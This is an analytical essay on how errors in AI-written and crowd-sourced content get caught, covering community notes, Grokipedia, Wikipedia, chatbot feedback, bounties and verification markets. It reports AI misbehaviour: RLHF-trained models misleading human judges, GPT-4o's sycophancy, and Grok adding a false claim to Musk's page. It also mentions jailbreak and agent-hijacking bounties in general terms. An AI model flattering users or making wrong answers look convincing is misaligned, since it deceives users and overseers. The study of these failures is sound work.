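Published notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. In a study that Wack and colleagues cite, posts had about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes in the two days after a note appeared than they would otherwise have had. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those that took more than 47 hours had little effect. A note can only reduce the spread that comes after it, so if 80% of the eventual audience has already seen the post, halving the remaining spread prevents only about a tenth of the total.

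The best argument for requiring agreement across viewpoints is that it keeps bad notes from being shown to millions of people. The posts that users asked Grok about allow a rough test. Among posts with a clear verdict, Grok had judged false about 71% of those on which contributors wrote a note calling the post misleading, and 81% of those on which X published such a note. Rating therefore improves accuracy by about ten percentage points.

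Grok's verdicts are imperfect. When the researchers checked a sample with a second AI system, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. The accuracy of published notes may also be higher than 81%, because 37% of the notes on supposedly true posts didn't dispute the main claim. They added context, for example, or flagged outdated information.

The extra accuracy leaves many false posts uncorrected. Of those on which someone had written a critical note, 72% never had one published. Strict agreement can also help people suppress corrections. Wack and colleagues cite simulations in which the scoring method held back more than 40% of helpful notes and a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could block notes on chosen subjects.

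Looser rules would let X publish more corrections, but most of the posts that Grok judged false never had a correction written. Of every 100 such posts, about 25 had a note calling them misleading, and seven had one published. If X had published all of those notes, about 75 posts would still have had no correction.

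## User reports on AI-written pages and chatbot answers

Readers of Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, can highlight a passage and suggest a change. xAI's language model Grok, rather than a panel of volunteers, accepts or rejects it. In the site's first few months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to figures that DiResta and Robertson cite from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. By comparison, raters take hours to judge notes on X. Because Grok decides so quickly, the number of corrections should depend mainly on how many errors readers find and report.

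### Most Grokipedia pages get no suggestions

Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by August 2026. DiResta and Robertson found that a small number of pages get millions of views each, while millions of minor pages have had no visits.

Even in the first month, when the site was smaller and in the news, users made suggestions about very few pages. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, collected all 13,116 suggestions made up to 24 November 2025. These came from 4,506 people and concerned 4,730 pages, about 0.6% of those with any content.

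The later figures are harder to interpret. DiResta and Robertson had no list of pages ranked by traffic, so they typed the 10,000 most common title words into the site's search box and collected the popular pages it offered. This gave them more than 300,000 pages, of which 34,519 (about one in nine) had at least one suggestion. Their method favours popular pages, so the share for the whole site must be lower. It could be as low as 0.6% if no page outside their sample had a suggestion. These shares slightly understate coverage, since a reader may check a page, find nothing wrong and leave no suggestion.

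High view counts don't guarantee many human readers either. Grokipedia's counter shows 83 million views of its Barack Obama page since launch, but the analytics firm Similarweb estimates that the entire site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. At that rate, the site would have had about 60 million visits over nine months. Unless it was far busier earlier, much of the traffic to that page probably came from software, which doesn't suggest corrections.

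Few people suggest corrections. In DiResta and Robertson's data, more than half of the contributors made only one suggestion, while 13 people made nearly 40,000, or 42.6% of all human suggestions. The most active volunteer suggested more than 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. Those pages make up less than 0.1% of the encyclopedia and reflect one person's interests.

Contributors also favour some subjects over others. Hadad and colleagues compared 845 pages that had at least two edits on both Grokipedia and Wikipedia during that first month. Wikipedia's editors concentrated on subjects in the news, such as politicians who had just died or taken office. Grokipedia's contributors preferred Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, and long-running controversies such as climate change. The comparison covers only pages that were already being edited, so it shows which well-known subjects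 people chose but not which pages they ignored.

Grok can also suggest edits to itself, and by February 2026 it was making more than three quarters of all suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). These suggestions seemed to come from trending topics and the day's news on X, so they probably added most checking where human attention was already high and did less to fill the gap.

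The suggested edits weren't always improvements. On 31 January, the day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's page that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Without an independent check of the accepted edits, these rates don't show how often the suggestions were right.

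### Rewritten pages lose Wikipedia's checking

Many of Grokipedia's pages began as copies of Wikipedia articles. It matters which ones the model rewrote, because a rewritten page may contain sentences that nobody has read, while an unchanged copy still benefits from whatever checking Wikipedia's editors have done.

Hadad and colleagues counted a page as unchanged if it still carried the notice crediting Wikipedia at the bottom. They used a regression to relate rewriting to four features of the Wikipedia original: views, references, recent edits and recent reverts. With the other three features held equal, pages whose originals had fewer views were more likely to have been rewritten. They write in the introduction that rewriting was more extensive for prominent topics, but the regression suggests the opposite.

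Low readership did not protect a page from rewriting, and it made rewriting somewhat more likely for well-referenced articles. The typical obscure page was not necessarily a rewrite, though. The number of references was the strongest predictor of rewriting, and pages with many references or recent disputes were rewritten more often. Obscure pages tend to have few of either.

The data come from the first version of Grokipedia, which had few pages on obscure subjects. With the other features held constant, a Wikipedia article in the lowest of four popularity bands had a 0.5% chance of appearing in that version, compared with 83% for one in the highest band. Most of the five million pages the site has added since are presumably on less popular subjects, and nobody has repeated the analysis for them.

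Hadad and colleagues did not test accuracy. PolitiFact reviewed a number of Grokipedia articles in November 2025 and found that text not in Wikipedia often lacked a reference, had a citation that didn't support it, or made misleading or opinionated claims. PolitiFact's findings can't be used to estimate an error rate for the site because they cover only a selection of articles, but they suggest that the new text needed checking more than the text copied from Wikipedia.

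### When reviews stopped for every page

Around 24 April 2026, Grokipedia stopped approving or rejecting users' suggested edits. On its page about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 edits submitted that day and none submitted later. DiResta and Robertson suggested adding the easily verified fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. They found that other users had already suggested the same correction, and that all of these suggestions were still pending.

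The halt in reviews is a separate problem from the coverage gap. It affected both the largest political pages and the page of a second-division football club, so neither low traffic nor a sensitive subject can explain it. The coverage gap existed even while reviews were running, because Grok could only judge suggestions that somebody had made. If xAI restarted the reviews, popular pages would get their corrections, but this wouldn't help pages without visitors.

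After the halt, new suggestions kept arriving at about 216 a week, or roughly 3,000 by August. If that figure covers the same pages as the backlog of 13,002, most of the backlog must have built up earlier, when the median decision still came within minutes. That median leaves out suggestions that never get a decision, as does the median wait for a note on X.

The current public log also understates how often Grok accepted readers' corrections. The site seems to have rewritten many of its articles in March. Each suggestion was attached to a particular passage, and when the passage disappeared, old approvals became rejections in the log. The actress Prunella Scales's page had ten approved edits from the launch week. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes.

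Errors on a frozen page can also reach people through chatbot answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. A person who gets an outdated fact this way may never see the page it came from or the form for correcting it.

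### Machine-written text on Wikipedia

Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article directly, but errors remain until someone who knows the subject and the language fixes them. Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, and many of the smaller ones have hardly any active editors. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that volunteers working on four editions in African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated text.

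The African figures are volunteers' impressions, and an uncorrected translation may still be accurate. But machine translation tends to be weakest in languages with little text to learn from, and these languages also have the fewest people available to check it. Patrolling new pages catches a lot on the English edition, but it requires patrollers who can read the language.

These errors can do harm even on pages with few readers, because AI developers train their models on text from Wikipedia. MIT Technology Review points out that Wikipedia may be the largest online source of text in a language with few speakers. A garbled article with ten readers can therefore affect later machine translations into that language, and somebody may use one of those translations to write another article.

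Larger Wikipedia editions have more editors, but machine-written text can contain errors that are hard to spot. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some of the translations had swapped sources or added sentences with no source. A draft about the French noble family La Bourdonnaye cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer editor, checked the page and found that it didn't mention the family.

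A reader would have seen a precise reference to a real book. Lebleu found the errors by checking the first few translations on a list, without waiting for a complaint. This small spot-check can't establish an error rate, but it didn't depend on how many people read the articles or how suspicious they looked.

Editors then agreed to block any of the association's translators who gets four justified warnings within six months and makes another such error. They may also delete the blocked person's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. A few errors can therefore lead to the removal of many articles, but finding those errors takes a lot of checking. The association expects 5 to 20 articles a week from a full-time translator. If one in ten of a translator's articles had a false citation, an editor would have to check the sources of about 50 articles to find the five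 needed for a block.

The association has also started using a second language model to compare each draft with the original. This could catch a sentence that the translation added. It would be less help with a false citation already in the original article, unless someone also gave the model the cited book.

404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who have searched English Wikipedia for unsourced and badly written machine text since 2023. Lebleu, a member, said that text from a model unfamiliar with Wikipedia's format is fairly easy to spot. This helps volunteers catch only careless text, and another founding member told 404 Media that a lot undoubtedly slips through.

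Wikipedia's editors have also made removal easier by letting administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Since March 2026 a guideline has barred people from using language models to create content, as thinkingemote notes in *Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup*.

Both rules speed up what happens after someone recognises text as machine-written, but recognising it is still difficult. About 5% of new English pages in August 2024 contained AI-generated material, according to *Wikipedia tightens rules to combat AI generated errors*, while hundreds of articles carried warning labels about such text. At roughly 500 new articles a day, 5% is about 750 a month. Editors may have deleted or rewritten many of these without labelling them, so the two numbers don't measure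 what volunteers missed, but labels are probably a poor guide to how much machine-written text there is.

### When only one person sees the answer

A better-informed reader may later notice an error on a web page. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person in a private conversation, so if that person misses an error, no later reader can catch it.

An error in a private chatbot answer misleads at most one person, unless that person passes it on. This is an advantage over a popular web page, where an error with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrected after each view will mislead a thousand people on average. But a flag on a private answer usually comes too late to help someone who has already relied on the answer. It mainly helps the developer prevent similar errors in other conversations.

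Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 2% of them are wrong. If users flag 1% of the wrong answers, the developer gets 200 flags for 20,000 errors, and the other 19,800 go unreported. Users also flag correct answers, perhaps because they dislike the tone or the conclusion. If they flagged one correct answer in a thousand, there would be another 980 flags, and only about one flag in six would point to an error.

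The nearest thing to traffic here is the number of times a model makes the same mistake. If each user who gets the wrong answer flags it with probability q, the chance that a mistake repeated n times gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a mistake that occurs once has a 1% chance of being flagged. The chance rises to about 10% if the mistake occurs ten times, 63% if it occurs a hundred times and 95% if it occurs three hundred times. So even if users are equally alert on every subject, they will flag the mistakes that a model makes often but miss most of those it makes only a few times.

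Repetition helps only if the developer can tell that the mistakes are the same. Fifty users may ask about the same drug interaction in different words and get differently worded answers. If two of them click thumbs-down without commenting, the developer has two unexplained complaints about two different answers.

### How often users give feedback, and what they notice

Users may flag fewer than the assumed 1% of wrong answers. In the study of Google's coding assistant by Nam and colleagues, developers gave a positive or negative rating to about 0.6% of turns. At that rate, if users rated right and wrong answers equally often, only 120 of the 20,000 errors in the example would get a rating, and some of those ratings would be positive. People probably complain more when they can tell an answer is wrong. The study covered software developers at work, so the public may behave differently.

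Voluntary reporting misses a great deal even when the reporters are professionals and the harm is physical. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

A longer feedback form or a more visible button can't help users report a wrong answer they believe. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so it's hard for them to judge the answers. Hadad and colleagues cite earlier work in which fluent machine-written text increased people's confidence in its accuracy, even when the text gave them no way to check it.

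In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people notice errors in a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training the model made people more likely to approve of its answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

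The models were weaker than current ones, and the time limit made careful checking difficult. But the hurried chatbot users in *Feedback by Design* didn't check carefully either. The result also shows that training on approval can lower p, the chance that a view leads to a correction, by making the same mistake more convincing.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows that an earlier form of user feedback had favored the update before complaints led the company to withdraw it.

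During this kind of training, other software scores a model's answers, and the model shifts towards answers with high scores. The score usually combines several signals. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

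User feedback misled OpenAI again before the launch. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. It launched the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

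When users approve of wrong answers, their feedback is worse than no feedback for finding errors. A user may click thumbs-up when a chatbot calls a bad business plan brilliant and thumbs-down when it criticizes the plan honestly. If the developer treats these clicks as a measure of quality, the wrong answer counts as a success and the right one as a failure. Collecting more clicks makes the measurement more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

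OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the user ratings contributed. The company also says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are most trustworthy when users can check the answer, for example by running a piece of code. Users who ask for an opinion on their own ideas may have no way to check it.

### More errors on obscure subjects

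The evidence suggests that models make more errors on obscure subjects, which makes it more important that rare questions get little checking. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a model's training data were relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. One large model, BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

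Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. Letting a model look up relevant text helped most on unpopular subjects.

These models are now several generations old. Current ones know far more and can search the web, so the old accuracy figures no longer apply. Still, there is reason to expect some of the pattern to remain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a regularity in the data. The paper shows that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to say that it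 doesn't know, and a search can supply the fact, but obscure subjects have fewer web pages and fewer people correcting them.

The flags may hide such a difference. The table splits the million answers from the earlier example into well-known and obscure subjects. It assumes users recognise and flag fewer of the errors on obscure subjects.

| Illustrative values | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects |
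|---|---|---|
| Answers | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 1% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Flags on wrong answers | 180 | 22 |
| Flags per 10,000 answers | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Obscure subjects account for 55% of the errors but only 11% of the flags. More worryingly, the number of flags per answer (last row) is almost the same for the two groups. A developer who compared these rates might conclude that the model was about equally reliable on both, although it was wrong eleven times as often on obscure subjects.

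Real figures could be less extreme if many people who ask about obscure subjects are specialists. To find out, a developer would need to measure the flagging rate for each kind of subject, which requires knowing about errors that nobody flagged.

### What flags can find that tests miss

User reports are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how common it is. A developer's tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of in advance. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for flattery, and public complaints made the problem impossible to ignore. Reports needn't be representative to reveal a new kind of failure, since a single clear one can give the developer something to look for.

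Having many users makes it easier to catch rare failures. Suppose a new failure affects one answer in 10,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing a case. A service that gives a million answers a day produces 100 cases a day, and if users flag 1% of them, the developer gets about seven flags in the first week. Drug regulators similarly look for unexpected side effects in voluntary reports, and rely on other studies to estimate how often those side effects occur.

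User reports work only for failures that users can recognise, and only if somebody spots the pattern. With the false alarms assumed earlier, those seven flags would arrive among more than 8,000 others that week. If each came from a different private conversation, a reviewer might take them for seven unrelated complaints. Users complained about GPT-4o in public, where they could read each other's posts and see that they were describing the same problem.

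## Paying people to check: bounties, markets and rewards

Most people who rate notes on X, patrol Wikipedia's new pages or report bad chatbot answers are unpaid. Even when several of them notice the same error, each may leave it to someone else. Diekmann (1985) described this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Suppose N people have noticed an error. If at least one of them corrects it, each gains a benefit b. Only those who act bear the cost of correcting it, c, which is less than b. Each person decides without knowing what the others will do.

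If everyone reasons in the same way, each person acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Acting gives b − c for certain. Waiting gives b unless all the others wait too. The two are equal when the chance that all the others wait is c/b, so each person waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people wait is then

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

| People who noticed the error (c/b = 0.1) | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
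|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

A person alone always corrects the error, because the benefit (b) exceeds the effort (c). In a larger group, people rely on each other, and each becomes so much less likely to act that the error is more likely to go uncorrected. But the chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b, so even a huge crowd will rarely fail to make a correction that is quick and matters a lot. If the effort is 80% of the benefit, two people fail 64% of the time and a hundred people fail about 80% of the time.

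The volunteer's dilemma assumes that everyone has already recognised the error, has the same amount to gain and lose, cares only about their own outcome and gets one chance to act. Wikipedia editors can see that a page is still wrong and fix it later, so the dilemma may delay corrections more often than it prevents them. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) cites an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes for somebody to volunteer. Somebody did in about 84% of the groups, and in two thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments.

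The assumption that b is greater than c may also be false, because a reader who has spotted an error is no longer misled by it and gains little from correcting it. If the correction is worth less to each reader than the effort of making it, selfish readers will never make it, however many of them there are, and corrections will come only from people who care about later readers.

### Volunteers in the laboratory and at work

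People volunteer more than game theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker gave 648 people a single chance to pay so that everybody in their group would receive €10. Paying cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In a group of about 100 with the €5 cost, 21% paid. The theory predicted that fewer than 1% would pay and that the group would have no volunteer about half the time. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the €5 cost and 41% at the €8 cost.

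There was only one group of about 100 at each cost, but an earlier experiment had a similar result. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals were less likely to volunteer in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups more often had at least one volunteer.

A field experiment comes closer to the work of checking outputs. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through an online job site to rate comments for hate speech. After a paid round, they asked each worker to rate another 30 comments. Everyone on a team got a €0.90 bonus if at least one member agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in a further experiment, in which the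 researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the bonus.

Larger crowds usually seem to get a job done if their members know about it and think it matters, but they waste a lot of effort. In a team of 300, about 150 people offered to do work that needed only one. However, the experimenters told everyone about the job and asked them to decide. Nobody does this for the readers of an obscure web page, so its errors are probably neglected more because few people see or recognise them than because of the volunteer's dilemma.

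### When a reward makes checking worthwhile

A bounty gives the finder a private reward, so there is less reason to wait for somebody else. Let c be the cost of checking one output, q the chance that it is wrong, and R the reward for finding an error. Someone who checks only for money, and never misses an error, will check the output if

qR > c

If a check costs $5 and the reward for finding an error is $500, checking pays only when the chance of an error is above 1%. Bounty hunters will start with the outputs most likely to be wrong and stop when the chance falls to 1%. If 900,000 pages each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, they will check none of those pages and miss about 4,500 errors.

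| Illustrative outputs | Cost of a check | Reward | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Need a specialist | $100 | $500 | 20% |
| Carry a small reward | $5 | $50 | 10% |
| Easy, but ten people compete for each reward | $5 | $500 | 10% |

Unlike volunteers, bounty hunters don't necessarily prefer popular pages. If the reward is the same everywhere and obscure pages contain more errors, hunters can earn more by checking the obscure ones. The organiser can also offer larger rewards where errors do more harm. If an error does $50,000 of damage, a check that costs $5 is worth making even when the chance of an error is only 0.01%. But if the reward is $500, people will stop checking once the chance falls below 1%, because they would lose money on average.

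People also have to guess q before they start checking. An AI system with a reputation for accuracy will attract few checkers even if the reputation is undeserved, and the lack of checking then helps to preserve it.

### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers ran into this problem because their systems rely on strangers to check each other's work. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with nobody in charge. On networks such as Bitcoin, computers called miners race to add the next batch of transactions and collect a reward. They are also supposed to check the batches that others add, but this is unpaid and slows them down in the race. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) called this the verifier's dilemma, because miners may earn more by accepting others' batches unchecked.

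Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the dilemma for a failure that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network in July 2015. They rejected paying for every check, because people could collect the money without checking. They also rejected paying only for errors found, because people would then check only when they expected to find errors, and a system that works well gives them little reason to expect any.

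TrueBit is a proposed market for computations that includes some deliberate errors. About once in every thousand tasks, the system forces the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and anyone who catches it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't predict which answers will be wrong, so they have a reason to check them all.

Planting errors can also make the $500 bounty work. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong and each check costs $5, a checker earns an average of 50 cents per check, so nobody looks. If the organiser plants errors in another 0.9% of outputs, the error rate rises to 1% and the average payout to $5, which is enough for checkers to break even.

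Seeding doesn't make checking cheaper, though. In a thousand outputs, the organiser pays for nine planted errors and one real one, so finding the real one costs $5,000. Raising the reward for real errors to $5,000 would cost the same, and so would paying a flat fee of $5 per check. But unlike a flat fee, seeding requires people to look in order to earn anything, and it gives them a steadier income than a larger bounty would, since they win about once in a hundred checks instead of once in a thousand.

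Jackpots also attract cheats, who could submit a wrong answer under one name and report it under another, or tip off a friend that an error is deliberate. TrueBit requires deposits larger than the expected jackpot and pays out less in total when several people claim it. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the verification fee would have to be 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation, partly to ensure that each task has at least one checker.

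An organiser who planted errors in AI outputs would also have to remove them before readers relied on those outputs. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones. If most of them are invented citations, because those are easier to plant than subtle misreadings, checkers will learn to look up citations and skip the rest.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) suggests replacing the jackpots, because checkers may still be tempted to skip the work. Under its scheme, several people each submit an answer, and the system investigates if they disagree. This suits computations, where a guess would almost certainly be wrong. It would work less well for reviewing AI outputs that are 99.9% correct, since two reviewers who approved everything unread would always agree.

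### Penalties and proofs of attention

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, studied rollups, which carry out transactions away from the main blockchain and post only the results there. Others then have a period in which to dispute a result, and one honest checker is enough to expose a false one. In their model, checkers put down a deposit and lose an amount L if a false result gets through. Checking is worthwhile when

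q(R + L) > c

If checkers earn $500 for finding an error and lose $500 for missing one, a check that costs $5 is worth making once the error rate passes 0.5%, instead of 1% with the reward alone. Planted errors could therefore be half as common. But bounty hunters and volunteers have no deposit to lose, and requiring one would put many of them off.

Mamageishvili and Felten also describe a way to give checkers a reason to do the work when every result is correct. Each checker gets a puzzle that can only be solved with the right result, and the solution determines whether the checker must post a short message this time. Anyone who skips the work doesn't know whether to post, and loses their deposit for failing to post when required.

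Suppose a check costs $5, a required message earns $100, a missed one costs $400, and posting is free. Someone who has signed up does better by checking than by skipping when messages are due more than 1% of the time. But at 1%, checkers would earn an average of $1 for $5 of work, so nobody would sign up. Messages have to be due at least 5% of the time for checkers to break even, and slightly more often to cover the interest they lose on their deposits. Penalties can make people do the checks they signed up for, but the average payment still has to cover the cost of checking.

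This method depends on checking that produces a result nobody could know without doing the work, such as the output of recomputing a set of transactions. Someone who reads a biography and finds nothing wrong has no such result to report.

Extra checkers can make matters worse here too. In one of Mamageishvili and Felten's examples, a check costs $1 and a successful cheat can steal $1 billion. A single checker checks 99.9% of the time. Twelve checkers share any reward, and each checks only 44% of the time. The chance that all of them miss a false result stays at about one in a thousand, but cheats try almost six times as often because the smaller rewards weaken each checker's incentive to check. In the model, everyone is out for profit. A system also still needs some spare checkers in case one goes offline.

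Twelve paid accounts may also provide fewer than twelve checks. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses operators who do the computation once and then claim attention payments under several identities. An AI company that paid per reviewer account could similarly pay for one person's opinion many times.

### Bounty hunters move on

Bug bounties provide evidence of how people respond to rewards. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch. They then declined in proportion to about 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so the weekly number after a year was about a fifth of that in the first week.

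Rewards rose for later bugs, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them. For a researcher who stayed with one programme, the expected payoff from the tenth bug was about a third of that from the first. Researchers did better by spreading their work across several programmes.

Each new bounty programme launched in a month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme. A launch at one company doesn't remove bugs from another company's software, so at least part of the decline in reports must come from people going elsewhere. Few reports are therefore weak evidence that a company's software is secure, especially when another programme has just opened.

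Payment didn't remove the advantage of popular sites either. Companies with busier websites received more reports, even after Maillart and colleagues adjusted for the average bounty. Busier sites may have more code and more bugs, but the researchers point out that finding a flaw at a famous company does more for a person's reputation.

New researchers seem to help more than extra effort from existing ones. Programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries, while most individuals found only a few bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues take this as evidence that each person brings different skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can reveal. They recommend recruiting newcomers and drawing attention to major software updates, which give everyone something new to search. The comparison doesn't prove that recruitment causes discoveries,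 because a programme with many easy bugs would also attract more people.

### What AI bounties pay for

AI companies pay well for some flaws and nothing for others. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional security findings, according to Pogorelec. The company also raised the reward for finding a universal jailbreak in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, in this case on a set of dangerous biology questions. Gray Swan, which runs contests for attacking AI models, has offered $300,000 for fooling AI agents (Nusca, 2026, *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*).

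OpenAI's public safety bounty has paid far less. DIGIT, a technology news site, counted two rewards averaging $500 within days of the launch in March 2026. OpenAI's older security bounty had by then rewarded 417 findings, with recent payments averaging $591. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, reports six safety rewards in total, with recent payments averaging the $250 minimum. A $250 reward covers five hours of work for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour, and only if the search is certain to succeed.

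According to the forum post, the most likely reason for so few rewards is that the systems are robust, but it may also be that few people know about the programme or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly. We can't tell which explanation is right from the number of rewards alone. It would help to know how many people searched, for how long, and how many reports OpenAI rejected.

OpenAI's public programme requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. According to the forum post, the detailed rules leave some room for less reliable attacks if the harm is serious. The threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it can exclude an attack that works one time in ten, which would still succeed against about 100 of every 1,000 agents exposed to it. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in private programmes that researchers have to apply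 for.

Other companies set similar limits on their bounties. In July 2025, Google's bounty excluded jailbreaks and Meta's covered only privacy and security issues, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). According to the forum post, Google also refuses to pay for reports of hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, so people earn nothing for reporting the errors that most users are likely to meet.

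This is sensible because a chatbot can produce any number of false statements, and a bounty hunter can get more of them just by asking more questions. If 2% of answers were wrong and each error earned $500, a check that cost $5 would earn $10 on average, and there would be no limit to what the company had to pay. Bounties work better for flaws that a company can fix once. An AI company that wants outsiders to look for ordinary mistakes could instead pay for a fixed sample of checks, or reward only the first report of each general type of error.

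### Cheap reports and expensive judgement

In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty. It had received a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*) attributes the pause to overwhelmed reviewers.

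Paying only for accepted reports helps explain the flood. If AI can write a plausible report for 10 cents and the reward is $500, submitters profit on average whenever more than one in 5,000 reports is accepted. At that rate, a company that spends $20 reviewing each report could spend $100,000 to find one valid flaw. AI also makes real checking cheaper, which lets people search for rarer errors, but a bounty rewards careless submitters too unless they lose something when a report is rejected.

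A refundable deposit would discourage reports that are unlikely to be accepted. If submitters lost $10 for each invalid report, they would need about a 2% chance of acceptance to break even. The deposit would also deter some honest beginners, who can't be sure that a flaw is real. Hale says GitHub responded to its own flood of bad reports by splitting its bounty into a public and a private scheme. A private scheme gets fewer bad reports, but it may exclude newcomers, who find flaws that regulars miss, according to evidence from Maillart and colleagues.

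### Why markets miss obscure claims

A prediction market pays people for being right about a claim, whether or not they are the first to report an error. A contract might pay $1 if the claim proves false. If it trades at 10 cents, traders as a group seem to think the claim has about a 10% chance of proving false.

The price is weak evidence if hardly anyone has traded. Before the first trade it is just a starting value, and after one or two small trades it may reflect one person's hunch. Traders can win only what others are prepared to lose, so if the available bets on an obscure claim add up to $4, nobody will spend $5 checking it. Elections attract people who bet for fun or out of conviction, but few people will bet on the birthplace of a minor composer, particularly against a stranger who may have looked it up.

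An organiser can make up for a lack of traders by subsidising a market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. In the logarithmic market scoring rule, a common design by the economist Robin Hanson, a setting m controls how much money it takes to move the price. If the market's starting probability that a claim is false is q, somebody who finds out the truth can earn up to m × ln(1/q) if the claim is false and m × ln(1/(1 − q)) if the claim is true, where ln is the natural logarithm.

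For a claim with a 1% chance of being false, this comes to 0.056m on average. To cover a $5 check, m has to be at least $89, and the organiser could lose about $411 if the claim is false. For a claim with a 0.1% chance, m has to be at least $632 and the possible loss is about $4,400. In both cases the organiser loses an average of $5 per claim, which is the cost of the check. Covering a million claims would therefore cost $5 million, the same as paying people directly, though a market can also show which claims traders doubt.

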